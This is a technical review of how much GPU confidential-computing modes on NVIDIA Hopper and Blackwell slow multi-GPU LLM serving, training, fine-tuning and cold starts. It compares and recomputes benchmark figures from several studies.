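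A shortage of GPU memory could reduce the number of answers the GPU can work on at once. At two bytes each, Qwen's weights would fill about 61 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving little room for KV caches. Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes on a B200, and a similar reservation on the H100 would take up several percent of the remaining space. Mistral leaves far more memory free, which would explain why it did not saturate earlier. This explanation is unconfirmed because nobody has published the memory use or queue lengths from these tests.

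When GPU memory runs out, offloading the KV cache adds slow transfers. Park, Thans and colleagues found that, in confidential mode, offloading could lengthen total response time by up to 50% compared with recomputing the caches. A server that is slightly short of memory may therefore slow down abruptly as traffic grows.

Median delays can also make confidential mode look better than it is. With 32 and 48 concurrent requests to Mistral, the median time to first token was 19.4% and 23.2% shorter in confidential mode, even though throughput was lower. Wang and colleagues do not report delays for the slowest requests, which matter most to a service that promises a maximum delay.

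They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity on a similar single-H100 server, then testing with real traffic. With 100 concurrent requests, Mistral lost 14% of its throughput, and replacing that would take about 17% more servers. Verma and Drean also give about 14% as a planning figure for saturated Hopper GPUs. An operator who measured only single requests in the 2024 study's setup would have planned for a loss of 5–9% and could run out of capacity at peak load.

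## Serving one model across several GPUs with encrypted links

The largest open models don't fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B, stored at one byte per weight, takes up about 397 gigabytes, while a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. An operator has to divide such a model among several GPUs, which then exchange data over NVLink for every token they generate. On Blackwell, confidential mode encrypts this data. The resulting slowdown depends largely on how the operator divides the model.

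### Four ways to divide a model

| Method | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs send each other |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, which they add up with an all-reduce, usually twice per layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Each token's data, sent to the GPUs that hold its experts and back again |
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model | Nothing, because each copy serves its own requests |
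| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | Each token's data, once at the end of each block |

Operators often combine these methods. In a mixture-of-experts model, each GPU can keep its own copy of the attention weights and run attention only for its own requests, while the experts are spread over all the GPUs. This avoids the all-reduce after attention but keeps the traffic to and from the experts.

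Under tensor parallelism, the size of each all-reduce between GPUs depends on the number of tokens the model is processing. For example, a model with 60 layers might represent each token as 4,096 two-byte numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. Each all-reduce then combines about 260 kilobytes in a decode step for 32 requests and 8.4 megabytes in prefill for a single 1,024-token prompt. With two per layer, prefill for that prompt requires about 120 all-reduces, which combine about a gigabyte of data in total.

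### Whole servers on Hopper, partitions on Blackwell

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode avoids link encryption by giving one customer the whole server, so a customer who needs two GPUs has to take all eight. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the mode works only on air-cooled servers.

Blackwell encrypts the links, so several customers can share a server. Yin and Wang found that their B300 server offered 15 partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Setting up a partition took 10–20 seconds. They ran two confidential VMs side by side, each with two GPUs, and each VM could see only its own. Inside one VM, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s, about 45 times as fast as from the CPU to a GPU. They had no time to repeat the test in normal mode, so this figure doesn't show the overhead of confidential mode.

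The host still runs the software that sets up the partitions, and a customer can't verify that software or the switches' routing tables through attestation. On Hopper, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's announcement of Protected PCIe.

Confidential mode also removes a shortcut for all-reduce. Normally, the switches can add up the GPUs' data using a feature called multicast, so each GPU sends its data once and its cores stay free for other work. Verma and Drean explain that Blackwell's switches are outside the protected area and can't compute on ciphertext, so the GPUs have to pass partial sums around and do the additions. Some software slows down even if it barely uses multicast. For example, SGLang's function for combining an all-reduce with the normalization step after it required multicast memory until NVIDIA wrote a patch that uses ordinary GPU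 memory instead.

Verma and Drean believe that Hopper keeps multicast because its switches belong to the protected group, and they give this as one reason for Hopper's lower overhead. But NVIDIA's operations guide lists the multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode too, so the loss of multicast may not explain the difference in overhead between the generations.

### Link speed on the B200

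A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* promised that performance "will not degrade" with the links encrypted. Asad and Grunseid measured a moderate loss on four B200s:

| Test | Normal | Confidential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Write by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| Read by compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.0% |
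| Write by compute cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The first four speeds are probably totals over all pairs of GPUs, since they are far higher than one GPU's links can carry. Expert parallelism uses all-to-all communication, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

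Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 10% for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but the speeds they list correspond to losses of 15.7% and 12.8%, respectively. They explain the 10% by saying that these operations overlap transfers, which hides some of the overhead. The recalculated losses fall within the 11–18% range of the simple copies, so they don't need that explanation. All-reduce may have lost more than all-to-all because only all-reduce benefits from multicast, but they don't say whether the unprotected test used it.

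Encrypted links slow small exchanges mainly through longer delay and large ones mainly through lower bandwidth. At the all-reduce speeds in the table, the lower bandwidth adds about one microsecond per megabyte, while the delay of a small write rose by about 11 microseconds. The two added times are equal for an exchange of about 11 megabytes. A decode step's all-reduce is much smaller than that, while prefill for a long prompt needs larger ones.

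### The same delay on unencrypted links

Verma and Drean compared the links on both generations:

| Measure | Blackwell, encrypted | Hopper, unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay per exchange, up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Bandwidth lost on large transfers | 11% | 6% |

Confidential mode adds almost the same delay on Hopper, where the links aren't encrypted, so encryption can't be the main cause. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to setup work that the GPU's firmware does each time it starts an operation involving another GPU. They couldn't confirm this because the firmware is closed. Encryption may account for some of the lost bandwidth, but Hopper loses about half as much even without encryption.

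The added delay is also close to the 12 microseconds that Asad and Grunseid measured for a kernel launch on a single B200. Starting a small write from one GPU to another may use the same slow command path. If so, a CUDA graph should remove most of the delay.

Their test of MiniMax-M2.7 supports this. With one request, the unprotected server took 5.8 milliseconds per token. A model with 60 layers makes about 120 exchanges per token, so an extra 10–15 microseconds per exchange would add 1.2–1.8 milliseconds and cut throughput by 17–24%. Measured throughput was 2.4% higher in confidential mode, which is within the noise. In this test, SGLang ran its own all-reduce function and used CUDA graphs for the decode steps. This server seems to have avoided the delay, which Verma and Drean expect to be hard to remove in software.

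### MiniMax-M2.7 on eight and four GPUs

MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. Asad and Grunseid stored it in a four-bit format and served it with the patched version of SGLang, with overlap and piecewise graphs on. As described earlier, repeated runs on eight B200s with 32 requests at once, 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens showed a loss of about 3%. When they split the model over four B200s instead, median throughput over five runs was 2,458 tokens per second in normal mode and 2,420 in confidential mode, a loss of 1.5%.

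The difference between 3% and 1.5% is not firmly established. If individual runs vary by nearly 2%, an overhead calculated from five runs in each mode is still uncertain by more than a percentage point.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the lower loss to the smaller number of GPUs in each encrypted all-reduce. Using fewer GPUs reduces the total traffic, but not necessarily the traffic on each GPU's links. In a ring all-reduce, a common method, each of *N* GPUs sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the data, which is 1.75 times for eight GPUs and 1.5 times for four, a reduction of only 14%. A four-way split also gives each GPU twice as much arithmetic between exchanges as an eight-way split, so any added delay is a smaller share of the step.

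Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight has a much larger benefit that has little to do with confidential mode. Four GPUs were almost as fast as eight, so two four-GPU copies serving 32 requests each would produce about 4,840 tokens per second. That is 23% more than the 3,943 that one eight-GPU copy produced in confidential mode while serving 64 requests. Two copies would store the weights twice, however, which leaves less memory for KV caches.

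### Why the loss shrinks with longer answers

In single runs on eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Repeated runs put the loss at 2,048 tokens at about 3%, but it still clearly shrinks as answers get longer. Asad and Grunseid conclude that prefill causes most of the loss. Its all-reduces are large and limited by link bandwidth, while those in decode are small, so a longer answer spreads the time lost in prefill over more decode steps, which are slowed less.

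They did not time prefill separately, but their throughput figures allow a check. When 32 requests are always in progress, the average request takes

32 × output tokens / throughput

seconds. Applying this to both modes gives the time that confidential mode added to each request:

| Input / output tokens | Normal (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Loss | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
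| 1,024 / 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 1,024 / 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 / 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 1,024 / 2,048, median of five runs | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.95 s |
| 512 / 512 | 2,171 | 2,010 | 7.4% | 0.60 s |
| 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,413 | 2,320 | 3.9% | 0.55 s |

The added time hardly changes when the answer is eight times as long, so confidential mode must slow down something that happens once per request, most likely prefill.

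The last two rows cast doubt on the second half of the explanation, that the added time comes from encrypting large all-reduces. A 4,096-token prompt sends eight times as much data over the links as a 512-token prompt, yet the added time was about the same. The added time is also too large for this explanation. With 32 requests in progress, an extra 0.8 seconds for each is about 25 milliseconds of server time per request. For the 60-layer model described earlier, a 1,024-token prompt needs about a gigabyte of all-reduces, and the lower bandwidth would add only about a millisecond.

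A fixed delay per prompt is a better explanation, such as from slow kernel launches or blocked copies during prefill. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs, so several hundred launches per prompt could add up to 25 milliseconds. But piecewise graphs should have removed many of those launches, and nobody has published a prefill profile that would settle the question.

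Asad and Grunseid also found that when the patched server was slower in confidential mode, its GPUs were busy for more of the time. They take this as a sign that the GPUs were encrypting NVLink traffic. However, a GPU also counts as busy while it waits inside an all-reduce for another GPU's data, so if one GPU starts late, the others appear busy too.

A fixed cost per request also explains why the loss grew with the number of requests, the opposite of the usual pattern on one GPU. A busier server starts more requests per second and pays the cost more often. The last column below multiplies 25 milliseconds by the number of requests the confidential server completed per second:

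| Requests at once | Normal (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Measured loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 177 | −2.4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 892 | 896 | −0.4% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 1,703 | 1,644 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 2,572 | 2,449 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| 64 | 4,170 | 3,943 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 128 | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5.4% | 7.0% |

Most of the differences are within the two percentage points by which single runs vary. Asad and Grunseid instead attribute the rise to a growing share of time spent on communication, which levels off at about 5%. Either way, a service that gives short answers to many users is likely to have a larger loss than one that gives long answers.

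### Longer prompts with and without tensor parallelism

Asad and Grunseid also varied the prompt length for two models, with 32 concurrent requests and 256-token answers. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs, using tensor parallelism to split attention across pairs of GPUs. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism for attention, so each GPU handled attention for its own requests. Its experts were spread across all eight GPUs.

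| Input tokens | MiniMax, loss | MiniMax, added time per request | Qwen, loss | Qwen, added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8k | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16k | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32k | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.8% | 0.8 s |

With tensor parallelism, confidential mode added more time as the prompt grew. Without tensor parallelism, the added time stayed at around a second while requests took longer, so the percentage overhead fell. Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference to encrypted all-reduce traffic after attention, which increases with prompt length and which Qwen's arrangement avoids. They recommend that arrangement for services with long prompts.

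The two tests differ in more than parallelism, though. Qwen uses 17 billion parameters per token, nearly three times as many as MiniMax, and ran in an eight-bit format on twice as many GPUs. Longer computation alone would make any fixed delay a smaller share of the total time.

Another of their tests conflicts with the explanation. MiniMax-M2.7 also ran with its layers split over all eight GPUs, on 32k-token prompts with 2,048 output tokens and 16 requests at once. It produced 1,155 tokens per second in normal mode and 1,159 in confidential mode. If each prompt had taken as much extra server time as in the four-GPU test, throughput would have fallen by about 5%. Overlap and piecewise graphs were on in the eight-GPU test and off in the four-GPU one, so having them off may have caused part of the growing loss. Running one model both ways on the same GPUs would show how much of the loss comes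 from tensor parallelism.

### Kimi K2.6 split four ways and eight ways

Verma and Drean changed only the width of the split. They served Kimi K2.6 on B300s with an unmodified version of vLLM, using tensor parallelism over either four or eight GPUs:

| Requests at once | Loss, four GPUs | Loss, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

The narrower split lost less at every load, and the gap was largest with few requests. This fits a fixed delay per exchange, because steps with few requests are short and leave less computation to hide the delay. All these losses are far larger than MiniMax's, probably in large part because of launches and blocked copies, since vLLM had none of the fixes in the patched SGLang. These delays also explain why Kimi's loss fell with more requests while MiniMax's rose. The patched server had already removed most of the delays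 that larger batches spread over more requests.

With one request, the four-way split kept 59% of its normal speed in confidential mode and the eight-way split kept 46%. The eight-way split would still be faster in confidential mode if it were more than 1.28 times as fast as the four-way split without protection (0.59 / 0.46), but Verma and Drean don't publish the speeds behind these percentages. For services that need quick responses, they recommend running two four-way copies instead of one eight-way copy, which agrees with the MiniMax results.

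On Hopper, the version of NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, can affect performance as much as the link itself. According to NVIDIA's release notes, version 2.26.2 can slow applications by up to 10% in Protected PCIe mode, and version 2.26.3 fixes the problem. NCCL is the only communication library this mode supports, so operators can't switch to another.

### Transfers between machines

Servers in a cluster normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid explain that data must instead go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the second GPU. Both transfers between CPU and GPU use the slow encrypted path through bounce buffers.

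This is a particular problem for prefill/decode disaggregation, in which one group of GPUs processes prompts and sends each request's KV cache to another group, which generates the answers. Nobody seems to have measured this in confidential mode, but the transfer speeds allow a rough estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, an 8,192-token prompt produces a cache of about 1.1 gigabytes. At 10 GB/s, the cache takes about 0.1 seconds to leave the first GPU and another 0.1 to enter the second, plus network time. Sending the cache in pieces would save some of this time by letting the stages overlap. A direct transfer over a 400-gigabit network link would take about 0.02 seconds.

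Pipeline parallelism should slow down less, because a decode step for 32 requests sends only a few hundred kilobytes from one machine to the next. Asad and Grunseid state that confidential mode adds essentially no overhead to it, but they report no test of this.

A badly configured connection can be far slower than these estimates. When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink inside one server, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network protocol and transferred data at about 10 megabytes per second. Sending the 1.1-gigabyte cache at that speed would take almost two minutes.

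TEE-IO could restore direct transfers if both the GPU and the network card supported it. Larger NVLink groups would reduce the need for network transfers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as running in confidential mode with "near-unencrypted performance", but no independent measurements appear to be available.

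## Training and fine-tuning

Training uses the same links as serving but sends different data over them. Verma and Drean describe a training run as a series of steps, often millions of them. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, much as it does in prefill. A backward pass then works through the layers in reverse to find how each weight should change to reduce the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The result is the gradient, which has one number per weight and which the optimizer uses to update the weights.

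Training a model on fixed examples involves no token-by-token decode, so the GPU doesn't have to wait for the CPU after every token. With large batches, each kernel launch also starts more arithmetic than it would in decode. But the GPUs may have to exchange much more data than in serving. In data-parallel training, the copies of the model have to stay identical, so the GPUs add up their gradients at every step, whereas copies used for serving work independently. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion weights, has a gradient of about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per weight.

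### How a ring all-reduce works

Suppose *N* GPUs each hold a gradient of *S* bytes, and all of them need the sum. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU divides its gradient into *N* chunks and exchanges data only with its neighbors.

1. In the scatter-reduce phase, each GPU sends one chunk to the next GPU, which adds its own version of that chunk and passes the result on. After *N* − 1 sub-steps, each GPU holds the finished sum of one chunk.
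2. In the all-gather phase, the GPUs pass the finished chunks around the ring. After another *N* − 1 sub-steps, every GPU has the whole sum.

The operation therefore takes 2(*N* − 1) sub-steps, and each GPU sends *S*/*N* bytes in each one. With encrypted links, a GPU must also encrypt one chunk and decrypt another at every sub-step. It can't forward the ciphertext unchanged during scatter-reduce, because it has to add its own values to the chunk first.

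If protection adds a fixed time *c* per message and a time *e* per byte, the total added time is roughly

2(*N* − 1) × *c* + 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *eS*

Going from two GPUs to eight multiplies the total fixed overhead of messages by 7, but the overhead that depends on the amount of data by only 1.75, because the messages get smaller as their number grows. Encryption therefore scales badly with the number of GPUs only if the fixed overhead per message is high.

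### Data-parallel training with emulated encryption

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published slowdowns. It covers training of two image networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), two versions of BERT and two of GPT-2. With four GPUs, encryption made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, a step took 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

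These figures come from an emulation. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for training on several GPUs in one confidential VM, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU functions to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the gradients. They don't name the machine they used for the multi-GPU tests.

The researchers compared their code with a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times were within 16% of the H100's for the ResNets and differed by an average of 1.3% for BERT and GPT-2. But this test used a single GPU, which exchanges no gradients, so it provides little evidence of how fast real hardware would encrypt traffic between GPUs.

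The emulation also doesn't match how Hopper works, because Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. Lee and colleagues deliberately assumed a stronger attacker who can read those links. Blackwell protects against that attacker with encryption hardware on the links, whereas the emulation ran encryption as software on the GPU.

### Overlap and bucket size

PyTorch normally overlaps most of the gradient exchange with computation. The backward pass computes the last layers' gradients first, and PyTorch collects them in a bucket. When the bucket is full, PyTorch starts an all-reduce while the GPU continues with the earlier layers. ResNet-50 needs five all-reduces per step, and GPT-2-XL needs 142. Without encryption, these exchanges took at most 2.6% of GPT-2-XL's step time.

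With emulated encryption, the gradient exchanges took far longer than the computation, so overlapping the two could hide very little of the exchange time. On *N* GPUs, each GPU performs 4(*N* − 1) encryptions and decryptions per all-reduce, which adds up to 1,704 per training step for GPT-2-XL on four GPUs. The GPT-2 tests also used a batch of only one example per GPU, so each GPU did little computation before exchanging the full gradient.

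Lee and colleagues then tried larger buckets, which mean fewer messages but less overlap. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures for GPT-2-XL:

| Bucket setting (MB) | Data per all-reduce (MB) | All-reduces | Encryption cost of each | Total data (GB) | Total encryption cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 | 145 | 1.00 | 6.4 | 100% |
| 100 | 123 | 49 | 1.08 | 6.0 | 36% |
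| 200 | 246 | 26 | 1.24 | 6.4 | 22% |
| 400 | 430 | 9 | 1.60 | 3.9 | 10% |
| 800 | 861 | 8 | 2.69 | 6.9 | 15% |

An all-reduce with almost ten times as much data had only 60% more overhead, so most of the emulated overhead was fixed per message. Lee and colleagues found that the 400 setting worked best, reducing the slowdown to 1.62 times on two GPUs and 3.03 times on four.

Sending fewer messages clearly helps, but these numbers are too inconsistent to show how much. Nine all-reduces of 430 megabytes cover only 3.9 of the roughly 6 gigabytes that the model has to exchange. It would need 14 or 15, and the total overhead would then be about 16%, no better than with the 800 setting. Lee and colleagues also report that the larger buckets made confidential training on four GPUs 7.31 times as fast. Together with the remaining slowdown of 3.03 times, that implies an original slowdown of about 22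 times, not 41.6.

Lee and colleagues also tested sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the weights and collects the rest as needed. On two GPUs, GPT-2-XL took 21% longer with encryption. They attribute the smaller slowdown to exchanging less data, but sharding normally moves about 50% more data than data parallelism, because the GPUs collect weights as well as combine gradients. The number of messages is a better explanation, since the sharded version made only five exchanges per step.

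### How far the emulation is from real hardware

The emulated encryption was several hundred times as slow as Blackwell's. Across the six models, an unprotected step on two GPUs took 0.2–0.8 seconds. Even at the low end of that range, making GPT-2-XL's step 41.6 times as long would add about 8 seconds. With four GPUs, each of the 142 all-reduces takes six sub-steps, for a total of 852, so each sub-step took at least 9.5 milliseconds longer.

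In link tests by Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode on B200s added roughly 11 microseconds per message, plus another microsecond per megabyte. With default buckets on four GPUs, each message is about 11 megabytes, so a sub-step should take about 22 microseconds longer. All 852 sub-steps would add about 19 milliseconds, less than 10% of even a 0.2-second step. This rough estimate leaves out slower kernel launches, but it suggests that the 41.6-fold slowdown comes mostly from slow encryption software.

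Hopper users who don't accept plaintext NVLink traffic can route it through the host instead, which *Confidential LLM Inference* describes as the only secure path between H100s. For GPT-2-XL in a four-GPU ring, each GPU would send and receive about 9 GB per step. At the 10 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured on an H200, this would take one to two seconds, depending on how well the two directions overlap. A step would then take roughly 2 to 11 times as long, but would still be much faster than with the emulation.

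### Results from real eight-GPU servers

Two studies from June 2026 measured training on real multi-GPU hardware. Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200 GPUs with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large models. Verma and Drean used NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel to fine-tune published models (continue training them on a smaller, specialized dataset). They tested full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights.

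| GPUs | Model and method | Links between GPUs | Extra time per step | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | 41B dense model, bfloat16 | Encrypted | 13% | 12% |
| Eight B200s | 41B dense model, FP8 | Encrypted | 24% | 19% |
| Eight B200s | 43B mixture-of-experts model | Encrypted | 11% | 10% |
| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | Encrypted | 27% | 21% |
| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Encrypted | 42% | 30% |
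| Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | Plaintext | 22% | 18% |
| Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | Plaintext | 48% | 32% |

Asad and Grunseid report extra time, while Verma and Drean report lost throughput, so the table converts each measure to the other. Verma and Drean ran each test once in each mode and took the median speed after warm-up, typically over 80–100 steps.

In their B200 tests, Asad and Grunseid used tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs for the dense model and expert parallelism for the mixture-of-experts model. Lee and colleagues studied a different kind of parallelism. With tensor parallelism, each GPU computes the gradients for its own slice of the weights, so there are no other copies to synchronize, but every layer needs all-reduces in both the forward and backward passes. In the mixture-of-experts test, the GPUs may also have combined gradients for weights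 that all eight shared, but Asad and Grunseid don't describe this traffic.

They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting data sent between GPUs. A rough calculation for the dense model supports part of this. At the reported 627 trillion operations per second, presumably per GPU, the server performs about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations in a 13.95-second step. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so each step covers about 284,000 tokens.

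A model of this size might have 48 layers and represent each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers. With four all-reduces per layer, the GPUs would combine about 900 gigabytes per step. At the all-reduce speeds measured on B200s, confidential mode would add 0.9 to 1.6 seconds per step, depending on how the test program counted the data. The measured increase was 1.85 seconds. Lower link speed could explain about half of the slowdown or most of it. Slower launches and fixed delays are likely causes of the rest.

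Gemma lost 18% of its throughput in full fine-tuning on the H200s. Link encryption can't explain the slowdown, because the links between these GPUs carry plaintext. Verma and Drean attribute it to several sources of delay in each step, including kernel launches, transfers between the CPU and GPU, encrypted CPU memory and the coordination of exchanges between GPUs. This coordination adds about as much delay on Hopper as on Blackwell.

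### Why FP8 lost more

FP8 stores numbers in eight bits instead of bfloat16's 16, which should let the GPU do arithmetic faster. Asad and Grunseid explain its higher overhead by saying that FP8 shortens the computation but not the traffic between GPUs, so the traffic takes up a larger share of the step. Their measurements contradict this:

| Format | Normal (seconds per step) | Confidential (seconds per step) | Added time (seconds) |
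|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 13.95 | 15.8 | 1.85 |
| FP8 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 3.5 |

The FP8 step took longer than the bfloat16 step even in normal mode. If both steps had the same amount of traffic, confidential mode should have added about 1.85 seconds to the FP8 step too, but it added nearly twice that.

The likely cause is the extra work of managing the smaller number format. The test used "delayed" FP8 scaling, which sets the scale for each group of numbers from the largest values in recent steps. This requires extra small GPU functions to track those maximums and convert numbers between formats, and usually small exchanges to share those maximums between GPUs. Confidential mode slows both the functions and the exchanges. Asad and Grunseid did not publish a profile that could confirm this.

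Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained six image networks on a single H100. Automatic mixed precision, which switches between 32-bit and 16-bit numbers during training, helped only with large batches. The changes below are averages relative to unprotected 32-bit training:

| Images per batch | Confidential, 32-bit | Confidential, mixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31% longer | 50.9% longer |
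| 1,024 | 6.7% longer | 7.8% shorter |

Asad and Grunseid explain that converting numbers to FP8 adds computation, which outweighs the benefit when batches are small. They recommend bfloat16 for confidential training on eight GPUs. Bfloat16 was faster than FP8 for their model both with and without confidential computing, but FP8 could still be faster for a model that gains more speed from it.

### Why LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning

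LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a pair of thin matrices alongside some of the large ones. Only the added weights need gradients and optimizer updates. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, the pair might measure 8,192 × 16 and 16 × 8,192, for a total of about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% of the original 67 million.

LoRA lost more throughput than full fine-tuning on both servers, although it would have lost much less if exchanging gradients caused most of the overhead. Verma and Drean explain that LoRA reduces the computation in a step but still requires much of the same coordination, so coordination takes up a larger share of the time.

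Counting operations gives a rough estimate of how much LoRA shortens a training step. Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token: two for the forward pass, two to pass the error back through the layer and two to calculate the weight's gradient. LoRA skips the last two for the frozen weights, so its step should take about two-thirds as long.

For Llama on the B300s, confidential mode made a full fine-tuning step 27% longer. The same added time would make a LoRA step about 40% longer (27% × 1.5), a throughput loss of 28.5%, compared with the measured 29.7%. For Gemma on the H200s, the same calculation gives a loss of 25%, well below the measured 32.3%. LoRA's matrices also need extra launches that do little arithmetic, which may explain some of the gap. The LoRA and full fine-tuning runs may also have used different batch sizes, and Verma and Drean don't publish the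 step times that would help separate these effects.

LoRA may not reduce the traffic between GPUs as much as it shrinks the gradient. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model needs far more memory than one B300 has, because the optimizer stores several numbers for every weight. That run must therefore have split the weights or the optimizer's data across GPUs. If the LoRA run also split the weights, the GPUs still had to collect the frozen ones or exchange partial results at every step. Verma and Drean don't describe how they split the models.

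By the same estimate, a confidential LoRA step for Llama would still take about 25% less time than a confidential full fine-tuning step, despite LoRA's higher overhead. LoRA also needs much less memory, so the overhead is not a reason to choose full fine-tuning.

### Training on one GPU

Training on a single GPU involves no gradient exchange with other GPUs, so the overhead comes from kernel launches and data transfers to and from the CPU. Yang and colleagues trained their image networks for 200 passes over CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. With 64 images per batch, confidential mode reduced throughput by 24% on average and by up to 36%. With 1,024 images per batch, the average reduction was 7.3%.

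Larger batches need fewer steps, and therefore fewer launches, to process the same images. But some of the added time per step must grow with the batch, because the average loss would have fallen to about 2% if that added time were fixed and the normal step time grew in proportion to the batch. The encrypted transfer of the images probably accounts for some of this growth. Text takes only a few bytes per token, so this transfer should matter much less for language models.

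Confidential computing can make fine-tuning a language model much slower when the job doesn't fit in GPU memory. Tan and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two older Meta models, OPT-30B and OPT-13B, on an 80 GB H100. They chose the largest possible batch, which forced the software to keep moving data between GPU and CPU memory. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 36.2% for OPT-30B and 14.0% for OPT-13B, which needed less swapping. With PipeLLM, the reductions stayed below 19.6%.

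### Training across several machines

None of these studies measured training on more than one machine, so they don't show how much confidential mode would slow training for the largest models, which companies train on thousands of GPUs. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, because gradients sent between machines would have to pass through the confidential VM on each one. GPUDirect RDMA, which normally avoids this route, doesn't work in confidential mode.

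The transfer speeds give a rough estimate of how long two machines would take to exchange gradients if each had eight B200s and a full copy of the 41-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per weight, each GPU would hold about 10 gigabytes of gradients. Sending these and receiving the other machine's at 10 GB/s would take one to two seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds over a direct 400-gigabit link for each GPU. If the transfer didn't overlap with computation, the extra time would add about 5–11% to the 15.8-second confidential step.

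The estimate assumes that all eight GPUs can transfer data at full speed at once and that the network keeps up. Smaller batches would increase the overhead, because the gradients stay the same size while the computation gets shorter. Saving copies of the model during a long run would also send data through the slow path to the CPU, which none of these tests measured separately.

These studies also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then trains on scores for them. Generating the answers involves decode, which would add the launch and copy delays found in serving.

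## Startup, attestation and loading encrypted weights

Serving benchmarks usually start timing after the model has loaded. NVIDIA's B300 benchmark, for instance, covers only steady-state inference. Before a confidential server reaches that point, it has to boot, prove what it is running, obtain a decryption key and load the weights. This sequence is a cold start. It is slow even without protection. According to *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), vLLM takes tens of seconds to load a model, compile it and work out how much GPU memory to give the KV cache. Confidential mode lengthens some of these stages and adds others:

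| Stage | When it happens | Public timing in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Boot the VM | Every new or restarted VM | Yes, but without a GPU |
| Accept memory | First use of each part of memory after a boot | Yes |
| Prepare the GPU | Every VM boot | Only for multi-GPU partitions |
| Fetch the serving software | Every VM boot, unless it is already on the disk | Only a warning about timeouts |
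| Attest the CPU and GPU | Every VM boot, sometimes also on a schedule | Yes |
| Release the decryption key | After attestation | None |
| Read and check the weights | Every load from disk | Yes |
| Decrypt the weights | Every load from an encrypted disk | None |
| Copy the weights to the GPU | Every model load | Yes |
| Finish starting the serving program | Every start of the program | None |

### Booting the VM and accepting its memory

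Misono and colleagues timed the boot of VMs with eight virtual CPUs and no GPU, taking the median of ten runs. The table gives the results in seconds:

| VM memory | Intel, normal | Intel, TDX | AMD, normal | AMD, SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| 64 GB | 3.2 | 15.9 | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| 256 GB | 4.3 | 24.0 | 5.2 | 30.8 |

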